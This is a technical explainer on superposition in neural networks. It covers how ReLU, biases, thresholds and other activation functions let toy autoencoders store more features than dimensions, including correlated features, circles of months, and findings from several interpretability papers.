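| Directions in the plane | Overlap between neighbours | Share of error removed |
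|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 67% |

The share approaches one half as the number of directions grows.

However many dimensions the space has, the overlaps among a large set of features cannot average much below zero. The squared length of the sum of n unit directions is n plus twice the sum of their pairwise overlaps. Because this cannot be negative, the average overlap is at least −1/(n − 1). Rudra and Kundu use the same argument to show that if every overlap is −ε or lower, there can be at most 1 + 1/ε directions, which is 11 for ε = 0.1. For 10,000 features, the average overlap cannot be lower than about −0.0001, while a typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions has a size of about 0.03. Negative overlaps of that size must therefore be almost entirely offset by positive ones.

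### When antipodal pairs give way

The limit of 2m helps explain which shapes appear in trained toy models. Elhage and colleagues found that, in models with 400 equal features and 30 hidden dimensions, the dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. At that ratio, the model stores about 60 features in antipodal pairs, the most that 30 dimensions can hold without positive overlap.

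The other shapes fall on either side of this limit. Tetrahedrons and triangles use more than half a dimension per feature and have only negative overlaps. Pentagons and square antiprisms use less than half, so they must include positive overlaps. These denser shapes become worthwhile at higher sparsity, when features are rarely active together and a small negative bias can cancel weak positive interference.

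Changing how often one feature occurs can reverse the transition. Elhage and colleagues started with five features, each active 5% of the time, which the model represented in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the others moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model did best by dropping it and storing the other four as two antipodal pairs, which removed all positive overlap among them.

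*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports a similar preference in models trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to increase the loss. The models had 100 features and 20 dimensions. In one experiment, 30 features had large values and the other 70 had values 30 times smaller. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest levels. The 30 remaining features are within the limit of 40 that can avoid positive overlap in 20 dimensions, and the sum of each one's overlaps with the other features was negative on average.

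The paper's measure cannot establish that the kept features were in antipodal pairs. It adds up each feature's overlaps with the other features, and the paper takes a total near −1 as a sign of opposite directions. But the overlaps also add up to −1 in a triangle and in a pentagon, where two of them are positive. The figures for dropped features are even harder to interpret, because the calculation first rescales vectors that have almost no length.

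### Features that occur together

Prieto and colleagues argue that crosstalk, treated above as an error to avoid or remove, can also help with realistic data, where some features often occur together. A positive overlap between two such features can be useful because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

Suppose two on-or-off features share one dimension. Each is active with probability p, and when one is active, the other is also active with probability q. If they are stored as an antipodal pair, the squared error is 2 when both are active and 0 otherwise, so the expected error is 2pq. If both are stored in the same direction with weights of 0.71, each readout is half the sum of the two values. This is exact when both are active, but when only one is active, both readouts are 0.5 and the total squared error is 0.5. Exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − q), so the expected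 error is p(1 − q). Storing them in the same direction therefore gives a lower expected error when q is greater than 1/3.

The shared direction has a lower expected error when 1 − q < 2q, or q > 1/3. If the features are independent, q equals p, so sparse features do better as an antipodal pair. But even very rare features can do better with a positive overlap if they often occur together. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the shared direction has an expected error of 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the antipodal pair.

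Elhage and colleagues had already found positive overlap between correlated features, although their models used it only when dimensions were scarce. They trained models on two sets of ten features, with all the features in a set active at the same time. With ten dimensions, the features within each set had nearly perpendicular directions, and most of the overlap was between the sets. When they put three correlated pairs into two dimensions, the two directions in each pair were adjacent in a hexagon. As the features became active more often, pairs began to merge, and the model kept only the sum of the two features in each merged pair. One pair had merged when the features were active between about 5% and 15% of the time, and all three had merged by about 25%.

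The preference for perpendicular directions makes sense because positive overlap can improve a reading only if the feature's own signal is too small. A direction of length 1 already returns its feature's full value, so positive crosstalk from a companion feature makes the reading too high. If the direction is shorter, that crosstalk can make up the difference.

### Linear superposition and principal components

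Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if it belongs to a set of features in superposition and a linear decoder can recover it within the chosen tolerance. If only a nonlinear decoder can recover it, the feature is in nonlinear superposition. The total R² of a linear readout is at most m for independent features, but correlated features can exceed this limit because a few numbers may determine many feature values.

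Principal component analysis, which the best linear autoencoder performs, already works like this. If ε_i is the error that remains in the output for feature i, then

crosstalk on feature i = (1 − |w_i|²) x_i − ε_i

where x_i is measured from its average. If all the variation in the data lies within m dimensions, ε_i is zero. The crosstalk then supplies exactly the part of x_i that the feature's own direction leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

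For example, suppose twelve features are the heights of twelve evenly spaced points on the rim of a turning wheel, so that feature k has the value cos(θ − 30°k) when the wheel is at angle θ. The two coordinates of one point on the rim determine all twelve heights, so a linear autoencoder with two dimensions can store them all. Its feature directions are 30 degrees apart and have a squared length of 1/6. Each feature contributes one sixth of its own reading, and the other eleven together contribute the remaining five sixths. Every reading is exact without a ReLU, even though neighbouring directions have positive overlaps.

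Real features also vary independently of one another, so some error remains. The method works best when a few principal components account for most of the variation.

### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues tested when a model with a ReLU would use this method. They placed twelve on-or-off features around a circle. For each example, they chose a point on the circle and made features closer to that point more likely to be active. Neighbouring features therefore often occurred together, like neighbouring months in text. They then trained linear and ReLU autoencoders with different numbers of hidden dimensions.

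The linear models found the principal components and reproduced the circle. The ReLU models did the same below six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, they instead placed features that rarely occurred together in antipodal pairs. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve directions can avoid positive overlap. That is probably why the change happens there, though Prieto and colleagues do not say so. In narrower models, some positive overlap is inevitable, and in the circular arrangement it falls between features that tend to occur together. Features arranged on a figure-of-eight or a sphere led to a similar split, with the ReLU and linear models' overlaps alike in two and three dimensions but different in wider models.

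### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples with known features and natural correlations.

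In a ReLU autoencoder with 200 dimensions, the directions for related words formed clusters, including ones for verbs, names and sports. A science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

The penalty favors constructive interference because it needs smaller weights. A feature stored with the ReLU removing its crosstalk needs a direction of length about 1, so n such features have a total squared length of about n. A projection onto an m-dimensional subspace has a total squared length of exactly m. In the example with twelve heights on a wheel, the two totals are 12 and 2. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, they would be 10,000 and 200. The word example overstates the difference in practice, since a narrow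 model would not store all 10,000 words at full length. But even six antipodal pairs in six dimensions have twice the total squared length of a projection.

Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters, so clustering does not show that a model stores the words accurately. A model can place a rare word in the right region by learning which words accompany it, while keeping little information about whether the word itself is present.

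Combining more text into each input also made the ReLU models' outputs easier to reproduce with a linear decoder. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to stronger shared structure, since fewer principal components then explained 95% of the variation. Longer passages also contain more active words, which makes a ReLU less effective at removing crosstalk, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

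### Circles of months

The month names showed the same circular pattern as the artificial features. In the Wikipedia data, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". A principal component analysis of the month data placed the twelve names in order around a circle, and so did an analysis of their directions in a ReLU model with 1,000 dimensions.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two months had perpendicular directions, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. This alone does not show that the interference between them is helpful, because a separate linear decoder can recover overlapping features by undoing their overlap, as with two directions at 60 degrees.

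The circle disappeared in wider models as the months' directions became nearly perpendicular. Roman numerals I to X, which are less frequent than the months, kept their ordered arrangement at widths where the months had already lost theirs. A single model can therefore use different methods for different groups of words.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, when they used text from the web. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. But they trained the transformer to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to ordinary language modeling.

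Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) link these circles to the statistics of text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observed that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in word embedding models, which represent each word as a vector, and their predictions matched large language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence containing two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that influences many words at once, which for months could be the time of year. Because months can form a circle without occurring together, the circle alone is weak evidence that the months improve one another's readings.

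Some circles form without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the total starts again from 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers tended to occur together, yet their vectors formed circles. The network had learned sines and cosines that it needed for the calculation. Keeping only the directions that represented them gave 94% accuracy, while removing those directions reduced accuracy from 100% to 3%. A network trained to give the compass direction between US cities similarly learned their map coordinates.

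Prieto and colleagues call sines and map coordinates value-coding features because the network stores a quantity along each direction. Words are presence-coding features because the network only has to detect whether they are present. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a model might arrange the days of the week in a cycle because it needs to represent how they relate. The autoencoder experiments show that compression can produce such a cycle even when the task doesn't involve order. Researchers can tell these two explanations apart by checking whether the items in a pattern tend to occur together.

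### Where the ReLU is still needed

The Wikipedia models still needed the ReLU despite constructive interference. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its R² was at least 0.5. By this measure, 522 words were in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, so most of the words the model could recover needed a nonlinear decoder. Since 800 dimensions could provide an R² of 0.5 for up to 1,600 independent features, the 522 words do not show that correlations increased the number of linearly readable features.

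The same word can benefit from both positive interference and suppression by the ReLU. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² scores above 0.5 on ordinary text but close to zero when each was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words made the output for "Beatles" more accurate. When related words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept that output low.

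"Christmas" had a reading of only 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" and "Day" brought it closer to 1. When a passage mentioned all the months, their contributions to the "Christmas" reading nearly cancelled. In every test passage containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure, related words such as "barometric" improved its reading.

The model therefore partly infers these words from their surroundings. This works well on text like the training data but fails when a word appears in an unusual context. For example, if a passage mentions the Beatles without the usual accompanying words, the reading for "Beatles" is almost zero, because the word's own signal is weak and the negative bias reduces it further.

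## Negative biases and thresholds as filters

A negative bias lowers the "Beatles" reading because it subtracts the same amount from a readout whether that readout contains signal or crosstalk. If feature i has the bias −t, its output is

x′_i = ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + crosstalk − t)

When the feature is absent, the output is zero as long as the crosstalk is no greater than t. Elhage and colleagues describe this as turning small positive interference into negative interference, which the ReLU then removes. When the feature is present, its output also loses t, an effect called shrinkage. With a direction of length 1, no crosstalk and t = 0.3, a feature value of 1 gives an output of 0.7, and a value of 0.2 gives 0.

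### On-or-off features in a pentagon

If features are either present or absent, longer directions can undo the shrinkage. Take the pentagon and let s be the squared length of each direction. When one feature is active with the value 1, its own readout is s, its two neighbours read 0.309s, and the other two have negative readouts. Exact recovery therefore requires

s − t = 1 and 0.309s − t ≤ 0

The smallest s that satisfies both conditions is 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447, which gives a bias of −0.447. With these values, the model recovers any single feature perfectly, which the pentagon cannot do with a ReLU alone.

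The table shows what happens when two features are active. The last column is for directions of length 1 and no bias.

| Active features | Their outputs | False outputs | Total squared error | Error without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | none | 0 | 0.19 |
| Two neighbours | 1.447 each | none | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 each | 0.447 on the feature between them | 2.2 | 1.69 |

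So the filter removes the error on single features but increases the error on pairs. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, the filter reduces the expected error from about 0.06 to about 0.03. Storing four features as two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth also gives about 0.06, so at this level of sparsity the fifth feature is worth storing only because of the filter.

### Twenty directions in a plane

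The same method works for any number of evenly spaced directions, as long as only one feature is active at a time. If neighbouring directions have a cosine of c, the squared length must be at least 1/(1 − c). For 20 directions, neighbours are 18 degrees apart and c is 0.951, so the minimum squared length is about 20.4 and the corresponding bias is about −19.4. The minimum grows roughly with the square of the number of directions, so 100 directions would need a squared length of about 500.

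Such a model computes each output as a small difference between two large numbers, so any extra input causes a large error. If two neighbouring features are active, each has an output of 20.4 instead of 1, and four absent features have outputs between 9 and 17. The total squared error is about 1,470, whereas a model that always outputs zero would have an error of 2.

Two antipodal pairs in the same plane would drop 16 of the 20 features and have an average error of 0.8 on inputs with one active feature. The 20-direction model has no error on those inputs, but it loses this advantage if neighbouring features are active together even once for every 1,800 single-feature inputs. The pentagon tolerates collisions much better because it needs far less gain.

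### Graded values

Longer directions can undo the shrinkage of on-or-off features because these features have only one nonzero value to correct. If a feature can take any value x between 0 and 1, its output in the filtered pentagon is 1.447x − 0.447, which is correct at x = 1 but too low for smaller nonzero values. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 becomes 0. With 20 directions, everything below 0.95 becomes 0.

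Scaling multiplies every value, while the bias subtracts a constant, so no single scale can restore all the values. The best choice is a compromise that lets some crosstalk through. When one pentagon feature is active with a uniformly distributed value, the average squared error is 0.064 with no bias, 0.032 with the full filter, and 0.016 with a compromise that uses a squared length of 1.4 and a bias of −0.3.

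Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the shrinkage remains in large models after the best rescaling. If the active values have mean v̄ and variance σ_v², and the bias is small compared with them, the remaining squared error on an active feature is

t² σ_v² / (σ_v² + v̄²)

The squared error that remains after rescaling is zero only if the active values never vary. If they are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, it is t²/4, so rescaling removes three quarters of the squared shrinkage error.

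### Thresholds against random crosstalk

The earlier example has 10,000 on-or-off features in random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions, with 10 features active. The crosstalk on each readout has a standard deviation of 0.1.

*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) explains that a ReLU without a bias turns crosstalk that averages zero into a positive drift, because the negative readings no longer cancel the positive ones. In this example, an absent feature has an average output of only 0.04, but the outputs of all the absent features add up to about 400, compared with 10 for the active features.

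A threshold filters out interference if it lies above nearly all the crosstalk and below nearly all the signals. A standard estimate for the largest of n normally distributed values is √(2 ln n) standard deviations. For 10,000 crosstalk values with a standard deviation of 0.1, this gives 0.43, slightly above the more typical 0.39. Active features read 1, give or take 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them from the crosstalk on almost every input.

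With 60 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.24 and the estimated largest false reading rises to 1.05, which is more than an active feature typically produces. A threshold of 0.5 lets through about 200 absent features. Raising it to 0.91 lets through only about one, but the model misses more than a third of the active features. No threshold works well, because the readings for active and absent features overlap.

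To keep the estimated largest false reading below 0.5, the number of active features must satisfy

k < m / (8 ln n)

which is about 14 in this example.

The guarantee that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for on-or-off features has the same form. Their bias is

b_i = −|w_i|²/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)

The first term places the threshold halfway between the values for an absent and a present feature. The second cancels the average crosstalk and is tiny if the directions nearly sum to zero. The guarantee is much more conservative than the estimate above. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, it applies only when fewer than four features are active on average, even if every overlap is as small as the Welch bound allows.

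Requiring a guarantee for every possible combination of active features is stricter still. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, the crosstalk on an absent feature is at most 3/7, while an active feature reads at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. Any threshold between these values works on every such input. With four active features, an absent feature and an active one can both read 4/7, and by their theorem no set of biases works for every combination.

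Even so, in the example with six active features, a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly the right six. Multiplying the outputs by 7/3 then brings them closer to 1. For arrangements like this one, the number of active features that a threshold can always handle grows only with √m.

### Soft and hard thresholds

A ReLU with a bias of −t turns a readout z into max(z − t, 0), which statisticians call one-sided soft thresholding. Hard thresholding also outputs zero below the cut-off t, but leaves larger values unchanged. The table compares the two for a cut-off of 0.5.

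| Readout | Soft | Soft, then doubled | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Doubling the soft threshold's output corrects a readout of 1 but also doubles the noise around it. With 10 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the total squared error is therefore about 0.4 with the doubled soft threshold and 0.1 with the hard one. Both are far below the average error of 9 from giving 1,000 features their own dimensions and dropping the other 9,000.

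The two rules correspond to different penalties. Suppose a decoder chooses an output a, which cannot be negative, to minimize (a − z)²/2 plus a penalty. If the penalty is ta, which grows with a, the best output is z − t, or zero if that is negative. If the penalty is a fixed amount c for any nonzero output, the best output is z when z is greater than √(2c), and zero otherwise. Penalizing the size of outputs therefore shrinks the ones that remain nonzero, unlike penalizing the number of active features.

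Sparse autoencoders have to estimate which directions are active in a language model and how strongly. Some use the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs its input z if z exceeds a learned threshold θ and zero otherwise. Raising θ removes more false readings without reducing the strong ones. But θ is hard to train because a tiny change in it leaves almost every output the same. The ordinary gradient therefore gives no information about where to set θ, and training has to rely on an approximation.

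A hard threshold still loses weak features, and any crosstalk that exceeds it keeps its full size. With 60 active on-or-off features in the example above, a hard threshold of 0.5 gives a total squared error of about 77, more than the 60 from outputting all zeros. A soft threshold at the same cut-off, without rescaling, gives about 21, because most of the false readings only just exceed 0.5 and shrink to almost nothing. Raising the hard cut-off to 0.9 reduces its error to about 23. Separating the cut-off from the shrinkage therefore helps most when the crosstalk is already well below the signal.

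Networks can also limit false readings by scaling down their outputs, which, unlike a negative bias, does not remove weak features. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports this in a network whose task is to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. When one input is active, the network's output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the slope is nearly the same for all 100 inputs. The paper explains this as a response to interference. Each active feature leaks into many inactive outputs, and scaling down reduces those errors enough to justify a slightly low output for the active feature.

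### How toy models learn their biases

In the toy autoencoder, a bias filters interference only for stored features, because the best bias for a dropped feature is that feature's average value. In the 20-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues, negative biases appeared only at high sparsity. The antipodal pairs at moderate sparsity did not need them, because a ReLU alone removes negative interference.

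In the 10,000-feature models that Guo and colleagues trained, the biases varied with the lengths of the feature directions. Narrow models had one cluster of biases for stored features and another for dropped ones. In models wide enough to store every feature, all the biases were nearly equal. When some features were more common than others, the common ones had less crosstalk and needed biases that were less negative.

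Guo and colleagues also worked out how negative the best bias should be. Raising the threshold reduces leakage on the many absent features, but adds shrinkage on the few active ones. When k is large but still much smaller than n, the best bias approaches

b = −σ √(2 ln(n/k))

where σ is the standard deviation of the crosstalk. For 10 active features out of 10,000, this is 3.7 standard deviations below zero. The formula converges slowly, and solving their underlying equation for values between 0 and 1 gives about 2.8. Either way, the best threshold is below the largest false reading on a typical input. A model trained on squared error does better by letting a few false readings through than by shrinking every active feature enough to block them all.

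Training can also make crosstalk easier to filter by changing its distribution. Guo and colleagues forced all the directions to have the same length and found that the variance of the overlaps reached its theoretical minimum. In wider models, the crosstalk also became lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a normal distribution has. Only large positive values get past a negative bias, so this lowered the loss at the same variance.

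### Starting training with negative biases

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether the starting biases affect which solution a network finds. They used 512 features, each active with probability 1/64 and with values between 0 and 1, so an average of eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions, so they overlapped in the input. The network had to recover all 512 values using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear layer without biases. There were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

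A neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response when each feature was activated alone. When the biases started near zero, the outcome depended on the learning rate. Networks trained at low learning rates had many neurons that responded to most features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had a single monosemantic neuron and five had two. All of these networks reached the same loss. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

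Jermyn and colleagues shifted all the initial biases by −1, far more than the typical neuron input of about 1/8 at the start of training. No neuron was active at first, so the loss gave no gradient. They therefore added a small decay that pulled only the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and switched it off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a similar loss.

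The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −√p, or −0.125 for these features. Networks that started below this level had between 0.6 and 1 monosemantic neurons per feature, and the number dropped quickly above it. The method also had costs and limits:

- With 256 to 512 neurons, negative starting biases gave a slightly higher loss. With more neurons than features, they gave a slightly lower one.
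- When the task was to compute the absolute value of each feature, a starting bias of −1 was not always enough. The networks also needed a high learning rate or a slower decay.
- As features became more common, monosemantic neurons disappeared. Almost none remained once the average number of active features was about twice the number of input dimensions.

The trained neurons behaved as the threshold calculations suggest. A feature with one monosemantic neuron had almost no output until its value reached about 0.4. When Jermyn and colleagues made features four times rarer, the cut-off fell to about 0.3. If the input directions had length 1, the crosstalk on a simple readout would have a standard deviation of about 0.20 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, putting the cut-offs roughly two and three standard deviations above zero. This matches Guo and colleagues' prediction that rarer features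 need a higher threshold relative to the noise.

Above the cut-off, the output rose quickly but stayed below the true value. Jermyn and colleagues explain this as allowing for the chance that the apparent feature is only interference. A single ReLU can bend the output line only once, and the network used that bend for the cut-off. Features with two neurons had a second bend, at about 0.8, above which the output followed the true value closely. An idealized version is

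2 ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(z − 0.8)

The function 2 ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(z − 0.8) is zero up to z = 0.4, rises with a slope of 2 until z = 0.8, and equals z from there on. Two ReLUs can therefore avoid shrinking strong values, much as a hard threshold does, but without the jump.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 neurons (one more than the number of input dimensions) that responded to many features. Together these neurons formed an almost linear readout that raised each output slightly in proportion to the feature's value. So the networks combined a threshold for each feature with a weak linear estimate, which retains a little information about values below the threshold.

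### Features hidden behind a bias

A bias can also hide a feature that the hidden layer still represents. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in autoencoders with 16 features and four hidden dimensions. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions and trained the model to reconstruct its inputs. They then kept the encoder fixed and penalized the output for B until it was almost always zero.

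The measure of detection was the chance that an input containing B has a higher output for B than an input without it, with ties counting as half. Across 100 models, that chance was 0.505 after suppression, about the same as guessing. Restoring only B's original bias raised it to 0.815. With a cut-off that gave about 1% false positives, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The weights still produced a useful score, but the negative bias had pushed nearly all its values below zero.

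Recovery was incomplete because a bias shifts every score by the same amount. Changing it can restore differences that the ReLU had flattened to zero, but if crosstalk gives an input without B a higher score than one with B, no bias will correct the order.

Restoring the bias also stopped working when Samanta and colleagues let the encoder change during suppression. When the encoder had the same learning rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and detection with the restored bias was only 0.501. Restoring the bias could reveal very little in that case because the signal had almost disappeared.

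## Other activation functions and normalization layers

A ReLU suppresses crosstalk by treating positive and negative inputs differently. An activation function can also suppress it by being flat near zero, which shrinks weak inputs of either sign, or by letting a strong output reduce the others. These properties suit different arrangements of features.

### The same crosstalk through different functions

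Suppose crosstalk gives an absent feature a readout of 0.2 or −0.2, while a present feature has a readout of 1. The table shows the output of each function without a bias.

| Function | Crosstalk 0.2 | Crosstalk −0.2 | Signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 1 |
| GELU | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| SiLU | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.73 |
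| Tanh | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| Sigmoid | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Square | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both look like a smoothed ReLU, but near zero they roughly halve inputs of either sign. Farther from zero they behave more like a ReLU. For example, GELU maps 2 to 1.95, −2 to −0.05 and 10 to 10. A network can use this by amplifying its readouts before the activation function and shrinking the results in the next layer. The toy autoencoder can't, because its activation function produces the final output.

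The sigmoid needs a bias because without one it outputs about 0.5 for an absent feature. If we multiply the readout by 9.2 and add a bias of −4.6, the signal comes out as 0.99 and the crosstalk as 0.06 and 0.002. This works well for on-or-off features, but a true value of 0.25 comes out as 0.09.

Tanh is a stretched sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. It outputs zero only at the point where it is steepest, so it passes weak crosstalk almost unchanged and reduces strong signals. A later layer can turn tanh back into a sigmoid by adding 1 to its output and halving the result, so this behavior is a problem mainly when the tanh output is the final answer.

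Many current language models use a gated function instead. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists SwiGLU among the most popular in large models. SwiGLU multiplies the SiLU of one readout by a second readout. If the two readouts are equal, crosstalk of either 0.2 or −0.2 gives about 0.02, and a signal of 1 gives 0.73. The signal is at least 33 times as large as the crosstalk after SwiGLU is applied, compared with five times before.

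### From ReLU to linear

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope α instead of replacing them with zero. It is a ReLU at α = 0 and linear at α = 1, so varying α shows how much of the benefit of superposition depends on removing negative crosstalk.

Take an antipodal pair whose directions have squared length s. When one feature has the value x, its own output is sx and its partner's is −αsx. The total squared error is

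x² [(1 − s)² + α²s²]

which is lowest at s = 1/(1 + α²), where it equals x²α²/(1 + α²). Dropping one feature instead gives an error of x² when that feature is active and none when the other is. If both features are equally common and so rare that they almost never occur together, the pair's loss relative to dropping one feature is therefore

2α²/(1 + α²)

| Slope α | Loss of the pair, relative to dropping one feature |
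|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 (linear) | 1 |

Sharing a dimension is worthwhile at any slope below 1, although the gain becomes very small as the function approaches a straight line. Slopes are typically between 0.01 and 0.3, according to *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), and sharing keeps most of its advantage in that range.

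Prieto and colleagues tested the two ends of this range in their experiment with twelve circular features, and only the ReLU models switched from a circle to antipodal pairs. There is little evidence for the slopes in between. The published comparison of activation functions that includes a leaky ReLU has only one entry for it, so only the calculation supports the middle rows of the table.

### Powers and small overlaps

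The square and cube functions are flat near zero, so they suit large numbers of features with small overlaps of either sign. They don't suit antipodal pairs, because squaring turns −1 into 1, which makes the two features indistinguishable, and cubing leaves −1 unchanged.

If one feature is active with value 1 and the overlaps are around 1/√m, raising the readouts to the power q makes each squared false reading about 1/m^q. The total over n features is about n/m^q, which stays below the squared signal until n reaches roughly m^q. For q = 1, this gives the linear limit of m features. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the squared false readings add up to about 10 for a linear readout, 5 for a ReLU without a bias, and 0.03 for a square.

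This scaling matches what Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved for odd powers and very sparse features. Their clearest result applies when p is below about 1/m^q, so that on average at most about one of the m^q stored features is active. They also proved that, for normally distributed values, the reduction in loss is at most a constant multiple of m, however common the features are. In numerical tests with a cubic activation, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions, the reduction grew in proportion to p at low p, as predicted, but the pattern at higher p remained unclear.

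Powers also distort graded values. A cube turns 0.5 into 0.125, and no single rescaling can correct that and keep 1 at 1.

### Toy models with other activation functions

In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) retrained the toy autoencoder with six activation functions. With 10 features and 5 dimensions, tanh models kept only the most important features at every sparsity level, much like linear models. Sigmoid models had overlaps among all their features once the data were at all sparse. GELU and SiLU models formed antipodal pairs, as ReLU models do, but shared dimensions less readily.

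With two features and one dimension, ReLU models nearly always stored both features once sparsity exceeded 90%, whereas GELU and SiLU models often stored only one. The GELU result is surprising because GELU can recover features from an antipodal pair fairly well. If each feature vector has a squared length of 1.2, the average squared error with one active feature is about 0.022, compared with 0.33 for a dropped feature. For equally important and very rare features, storing both gives about an eighth of the loss from dropping one. The GELU models may not have reached the best weights, which is a known risk with sparse features.

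Lad and Kostolansky also trained models with 200 equally important features and 20 dimensions. ReLU models tended to stay at 1 or 0.5 dimensions per feature as sparsity changed, and none of the other functions produced these plateaus. Lad and Kostolansky report that sigmoid and SoLU (described below) packed nearly 20 features into each dimension at high sparsity. The models had only 10 features per dimension, so this figure cannot be a plain count. *Toy Models of Superposition* calculates dimensions per feature by dividing the number of dimensions by the total squared length of the feature directions. If Lad and Kostolansky did the same, long directions would inflate the number of features per dimension, and a sigmoid needs long directions to produce outputs near 0 and 1.

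Counting the features that a decoder can recover would avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues call such a measure the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features per dimension that a single decoder of a given type can recover within a chosen tolerance. For a sparse antipodal pair, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one if the tolerance is strict.

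A larger but more informal comparison, *minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, covers 26 alternatives to ReLU. Superposition was greatest with leaky ReLU, GELU and softplus (a smooth function that is always positive), and very limited with tanh. It also appeared, at small amplitude, with "shrink" functions, which reduce weak inputs of either sign. These results broadly fit the idea that either asymmetry or a flat region can suppress crosstalk. According to the write-up, the strange sigmoid results may come from a bug. The write-up also lists GELU among the functions with the most superposition, but reports less superposition with GELU than with ReLU as sparsity increases.

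Losses hardly differed between functions, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.001. The post suggests that one could therefore reduce superposition with little loss in performance. However, at the highest sparsity tested, 99.9%, even a model that always outputs zero has an average squared error of only about 0.0003 per feature. To judge how much performance suffers, one would need to compare each loss with that of a model that always outputs zero.

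### Softmax outputs

A language model's final layer produces a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so crosstalk can raise the loss only by changing the differences between scores.

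Amplifying the scores before a softmax helps suppress interference, although amplification does not help a linear readout. If the correct token has a score of 1 and two others have 0.2 and −0.2, its probability is 0.57. Multiplying all three scores by 10 raises it to 0.9997. This works even for 20 features with evenly spaced directions in a plane, provided exactly one is active. The active feature's score is 1 and its nearest neighbours' scores are 0.951, so multiplying the scores by 200 gives it a probability of 0.9999. However, if crosstalk lifts a wrong token's score above the correct one's, amplification can give the wrong token a high probability.

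In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein cited cross-entropy as part of their reason for counting only the error on the target feature. The comparison is only partial, since cross-entropy also penalizes a high score on a wrong token because that score lowers the probability of the right token.

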